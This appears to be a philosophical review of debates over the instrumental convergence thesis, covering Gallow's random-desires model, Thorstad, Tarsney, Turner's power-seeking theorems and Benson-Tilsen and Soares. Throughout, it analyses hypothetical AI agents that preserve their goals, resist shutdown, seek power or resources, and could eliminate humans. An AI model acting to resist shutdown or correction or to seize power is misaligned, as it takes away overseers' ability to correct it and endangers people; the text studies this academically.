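Thorstad uses a similar example against Turner and colleagues' theorem about keeping options open. He replaces the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with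 this reply, but he points out that it gives up the method of counting options, which was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown. Gallow's bias towards more choices has the same weakness if the extra choices lead to outcomes that Sia values alike.

### Do the biases point to catastrophe?

Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards choices that allow for more choices later, and, in many decisions, towards keeping her desires. Only the last is on Bostrom's list. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, though he doesn't prove that there is no such bias in the decisions a superintelligence would actually face.

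He concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" a prediction of catastrophe. A world without humans might be more predictable, for instance, but the act of *eliminating* humans might not be, because its results could depend heavily on how humanity responds. Humans might also threaten Sia's existence, and so her future choices. But other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions on her, so a future without them might contain fewer decisions. Thorstad accepts this reply.

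Desire preservation looks more threatening. If Sia wants to keep her desires, she may resist when we try to shut her down to change them, and she may see humans as a lasting danger. Gallow answers that humans could also help her get what she wants, depending on what that is, and that other biases might outweigh this one in a complex decision. Even a bias towards exterminating humanity would not make extermination likely.

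In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe depends on agents that would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He objects that such a catastrophe would make many final goals much harder to achieve. This objection is weaker in Gallow's model, where a world in which humanity dies out is, on average, no better or worse for Sia than any other.

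### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge goal preservation, the one item on the list that Gallow confirms. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent can abandon a final goal without being instrumentally irrational. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality.

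In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. So she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

The obvious objection is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. Southan, Ward and Semler reply that ensuring you will later lack the means to your goal is normally irrational, but not when the missing means is the goal itself. Marian can fail to get the wall painted only after she has stopped wanting it painted. A critic of the paper answered on the forum LessWrong that means-irrationality is *not taking a necessary means*, rather than failing to achieve the goal. When Marian decides, she wants a blue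 wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses the button.

The critic is right about agents who maximise expected utility by their present desires, as Sia does. Her present desire function assigns a value to the world in which she changes her desires. If that value is lower than the value she expects from keeping them, changing them is irrational for her when she decides. Another commenter distinguished an agent that maximises Σ V₀(s_t), evaluating each future state s_t by its present values, from one that maximises Σ V_t(s_t), evaluating each state by the values it will have then. The second kind of agent would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

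Southan replied that the argument assumes neither formula. An agent could judge the future by its current goal and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it happens after the agent has lost that goal. Some of Sia's possible desire functions fit this pattern, since she might want the wall to be blue only while she has that desire. But if the values she assigns to different worlds are independent, we have no reason to expect that pattern.

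Southan also grants that keeping a goal is usually useful, and says that the paper makes no prediction about what an agent will do. It denies only that instrumental rationality forbids an agent from dropping its goals. Gallow doesn't need such a prohibition, because he claims only that in many decisions Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.

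## Is the random-desires reading fair to the original authors?

Bostrom and Omohundro never wrote about drawing desires at random. Gallow added that step, so his negative results count against their thesis only if the step captures what they meant or something their argument needs.

### The case for the reading

Bostrom and Omohundro both invite the random-desires reading. Bostrom writes that we may be able to predict some of a superintelligence's behavior "even if we know virtually nothing" about its final goals, and Omohundro says "I don't care what the goal is". If we know nothing about what an agent wants, we have no reason to expect it to prefer one world to another, which is the first of Gallow's conditions for random sampling.

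Bostrom also begins his paper by warning against anthropomorphism. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, he says, but they are close neighbours in the space of possible minds. Gallow applies this warning to the convergence thesis. If we test the thesis by thinking up a few goals and asking whether resources would help with them, we will probably think of goals that make sense to humans. Gallow avoids this by assigning probabilities to every possible desire function.

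When a reader of his 2023 draft doubted that the model had much to do with reality, Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of and was "trying to be charitable to the thesis". He asked which distribution he should use instead if that one was wrong. The request is reasonable because Bostrom's remark about "almost any final goal" depends on how we weigh goals against one another. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the thesis than Gallow, also tests it on agents with randomly generated goals.

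### Possible goals and probable goals

Gallow argues from the orthogonality thesis that if we create Sia without designing her desires, we should think of ourselves as sampling from all possible desires. But that thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so we can't infer from it how likely each combination is.

Bostrom doesn't treat all goals as equally probable. He thinks simple goals are easier to build in than human values, and he expects that we can sometimes predict an agent's goals from its designers' intentions or from the human brain they copied to make it. He presents convergence as another way to predict behavior, one that works without "detailed knowledge" of the agent's final goals, but we can lack detailed knowledge and still know more than virtually nothing. Omohundro dismisses a self-referential utility function as "probably not the sort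 of system we want to design". So although he doesn't care what the goal is, he is thinking of goals that somebody might give a machine.

Random sampling almost never produces goals like these. Suppose that ten worlds differ in how many paperclips they contain, and that Sia's values for them are independent and have the same distribution. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to rank the worlds, all equally probable, so she has about a one in 3.6 million chance of ranking them by the number of paperclips. Very few of the rankings follow a rule that we could state briefly, so Bostrom's agents, which count sand or calculate pi, are extremely unusual in the population from which Gallow draws Sia.

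This matters more for Bostrom's official statement, where he writes of "a wide range of final goals", than for the sentence about "almost any" goal. Simple goals could make up a wide range even if they are a tiny share of all possible desire functions. Gallow's results could therefore refute the "almost any" claim without refuting the "wide range" claim. But Bostrom still needs some probability distribution over goals, because the "wide range" claim supports a prediction about an agent only if the agent's goal is likely to fall within that range.

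Bostrom also hedges about circumstances, with the phrase "a wide range of situations". In the draft, Gallow calls the thesis "mostly false" because, for most items on the list, there are decisions in which a random Sia is no more likely to pursue the item than not. But a claim about a wide range of situations allows some exceptions. Gallow makes the same point about goals when he says that a suicidal agent is no counterexample to a claim about what is likely.

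Proposition 3 gives Gallow a stronger argument, since it covers every one-off choice between two acts. But Bostrom's reasons for thinking an agent would seek resources concern what it can do with them later, so decisions in several stages are the more important test. Gallow doesn't claim to know how often a superintelligence would face each kind of decision.

### Goals about outcomes

Most of the goals in the original texts concern what happens in the world. One of Bostrom's agents wants to maximise the number of paperclips in its future lightcone, the part of the universe it can still affect. Omohundro recommends writing a chess robot's utility function in terms of "what you actually want to happen in the world". Such an agent cares about an upgrade only for what it leads to. But in a grand-world decision, Gallow's Sia may also love or hate upgrading for its own sake.

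Bostrom doesn't rule out desires of this kind. He mentions a singleton whose final value requires it to avoid some technology, and one of his example goals, calculating pi indefinitely, is an activity. But he treats an aversion to a useful means as an exception. Under Gallow's conditions, the values Sia assigns to two worlds that differ only in how she reached an outcome are as unrelated as those she assigns to any other two worlds, so she cares as much about the means as about the outcome.

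Gallow is right that we shouldn't assume Sia has no preferences about her own acts, but it doesn't follow that we should give those preferences so much weight. Tarsney suggests that if we are ignorant of an agent's basic preferences, an intrinsic aversion to seeking power is as likely as an intrinsic attraction to it. Such preferences would make the agent less predictable, but he thinks the agent might still be more likely on balance to choose the more powerful position.

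In his official statement of the thesis, Bostrom also writes of increasing the chances that a goal will be "realized". Sharadin argues that if agents can have any goals at all, this kind of argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. He considers two accounts, one based on probability and one based on fit, and argues that neither supports dangerous convergence. Gallow doesn't need such an account because he compares expected utilities, but anyone who rejects his use of random desires and returns to Bostrom's wording does.

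### The exchange under the 2023 draft

Gallow posted the draft on 14 June 2023. One commenter argued that convergence is about putting yourself in a better position to pursue your goals later, so results about one-off choices are irrelevant. The commenter proposed a different test, in which the state of the world is a list of 1,000 numbers and an agent has a million turns to edit them. The agent can also spend turns gaining intelligence, technology or resources, which give it more control over its later edits. The commenter expected most agents with random utility functions to seek these things early.

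Gallow answered that he was not at all confident about what would happen in this case. He had proved that a resolute Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two contingency plans. He thought two of the biases he had identified would have opposite effects here. More plans begin with an act that leads to more choices, but plans that seek power are somewhat less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

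The commenter replied that comparing two plans doesn't show how the best plans are likely to begin. Suppose plan A is a million small edits, and plan B is one improvement in technology followed by 999,999 larger edits. Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, but almost all the plans that turn out to be best could still begin by improving technology.

The commenter is right about this, as one of Gallow's own examples illustrates. In "Take or Wait?", Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, yet she waits on the first day with probability 9/10 because waiting leads to more plans. The commenter therefore revised the test so that the agent has the same number of acts available whether or not it improves its technology, and knows exactly what each act will do. For example, an edit might change a number by 0.01 without the technology and by 0.1 with it. Neither of Gallow's biases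 applies to the revised test, but the commenter still expected the agent to want the technology, while granting that this depends "a little" on the distribution of desires.

The result depends heavily on the distribution, as a smaller example shows. Suppose Sia first chooses whether to upgrade her technology, then chooses one of four acts either way. Her plan determines which of the eight possible histories occurs. If her values for all eight are independent and have the same distribution, each history has a 1/8 chance of being the best. Four of them begin with upgrading, so she upgrades with probability 1/2, however useful the technology is.

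Uncertainty could make this probability much lower. Suppose the four acts after upgrading have such unpredictable results that each has an expected utility very close to μ, the average value of a world. Sia will then upgrade only if all four histories without the upgrade are worth less than μ, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16.

Now suppose that everything is certain again but Sia cares only about the end state. With the upgrade, her four acts lead to four different end states. Without it, they lead to only two others, because her tools are too weak to produce finer differences. Each of the six end states has a 1/6 chance of being the best, and she needs the upgrade to reach four of them, so she upgrades with probability 2/3. If instead the two end states she can reach without upgrading are among the four she can reach with it, she never has a reason to refuse the upgrade, and half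 the time she needs it to get what she most wants.

Sia could also care about the whole history, if she values similar histories similarly. Without the technology she can make only small changes, so her four histories might be nearly alike and have nearly the same value. They would then count as little more than one draw from the distribution. If the four upgraded histories are very different from one another and from the rest, they count as four draws, and the probability of upgrading approaches 4/5. Another commenter criticized Gallow's independence condition on these grounds and suggested a distribution on which the values of similar worlds are correlated.

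Correlation can also make upgrading less likely. If the upgrade led to much the same future whatever Sia did next, while her other four histories differed greatly, the probability of upgrading would approach 1/5. The dispute therefore depends on whether Sia values histories similarly when they end similarly, and on whether technology lets her reach a greater variety of endings. Gallow's independence condition rules out the first, while Bostrom's remarks about what mature technology can do with matter and energy support the second.

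### Other formal versions

Other authors who formalised the thesis usually defined desires over outcomes or states, which helps explain why they found more convergence than Gallow did.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions and give the agent a utility function that adds up the values of the regions' final states. They don't assign probabilities to goals, and their theorems cover only agents that care less about a region than about what its resources could achieve elsewhere.

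In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy "Bit Universe", each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit for energy and use the energy to change another bit from 0 to 1. It values the 1s in each region according to that region's weight. If the weight is zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all the region's bits, or all but one. If the weight is positive, the agent leaves at most one 0 there, because it turns the others into 1s or burns them. They conclude that in either case such an agent wouldn't leave alone a region inhabited by humans.

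Gallow's Sia almost never meets their conditions. To be exactly indifferent to a region, Sia would have to value some worlds equally, which Gallow's technical condition rules out. And if each world's value is set independently, it almost never equals the sum of its regions' values. Their theorems describe what agents with a certain structure of goals will do, but not how common that structure is.

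In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues 2019, cited by Gallow as 2021), the agent receives rewards for the states it visits. "Most" refers to the ways of reassigning a given set of rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in state A or state B. It cares about its long-run average reward, and the three end states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 5 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is best in the other four.

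This count comes out the same for any three different rewards, so it doesn't depend on a distribution over reward functions. But to turn it into a probability of 2/3, we have to assume that the six orders are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people might be more likely to specify some of them than others, and later add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The result also depends on what a state includes. If each end state included Sia's whole route, the upgrade example would have four end states on each side, so counting them would favour neither side.

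Tarsney uses a probability distribution over the utilities an agent might assign to the final outcomes of a decision tree. He requires that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how probable the assignment is, that the distribution rules out no region of possible utility functions, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't require the outcomes' utilities to be independent of each other, because he thinks ignorance alone doesn't justify that assumption.

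Tarsney measures power by the *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random desires is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, since a living agent can get roughly the results of being dead by doing nothing. But Gallow's grand-world Sia may value being dead very differently from being alive but idle. In her decisions, no world can result from two different acts, so the lotteries available after one act never include those available after another. Tarsney's two results therefore don't apply.

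Tarsney also shows that his conditions leave many choices undecided. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome of its choice and face equal chances of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless gets 1/9 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Both patterns are compatible with complete ignorance about which outcomes the agent likes, so we can't say which position a random agent will probably choose until we know more about the distribution of desires.

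Tarsney thinks this matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power tempting unless seeking it had serious downsides or their prospects were already very good. If future agents live among many others of similar strength, he thinks we may learn relatively little about them from instrumental convergence.

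### Random goals and trained goals

Another commenter on Gallow's draft objected from the opposite direction, saying that he had conceded too much by accepting talk of "random" goals at all. The commenter was inclined to accept his conclusion that convergence gives little support to predictions of catastrophe, but considered talk of random goals arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst. On this view, the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that results from how people actually train AI systems. It is far from obvious that this distribution favours dangerous goals.

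Someone else in the thread compared arguments that ignore this structure to a misuse of the "no free lunch" theorem, on which all search methods do equally well averaged over every possible problem. Real problems have patterns that a good method can exploit, so it is a mistake to infer from the theorem, as some people have, that AI can't make much progress. Real desires presumably have patterns too. The comparison also counts against Gallow's negative results, because his independence condition removes the patterns that might make resources generally useful.

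Gallow agrees with much of this. He calls the effects of training a "fair concern" but sets them aside, and he ends the draft by calling for empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. He uses the random draw to interpret Bostrom, not to forecast what engineers will build. Tarsney likewise says he has given no reason to think actual AI agents' goals will be close to random.

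Training can produce unintended goals that are not random. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also came to collect keys for their own sake, and so ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It came to chop them down as quickly as possible, which caused deforestation in new environments. Both goals were close to the tasks the designers had set.
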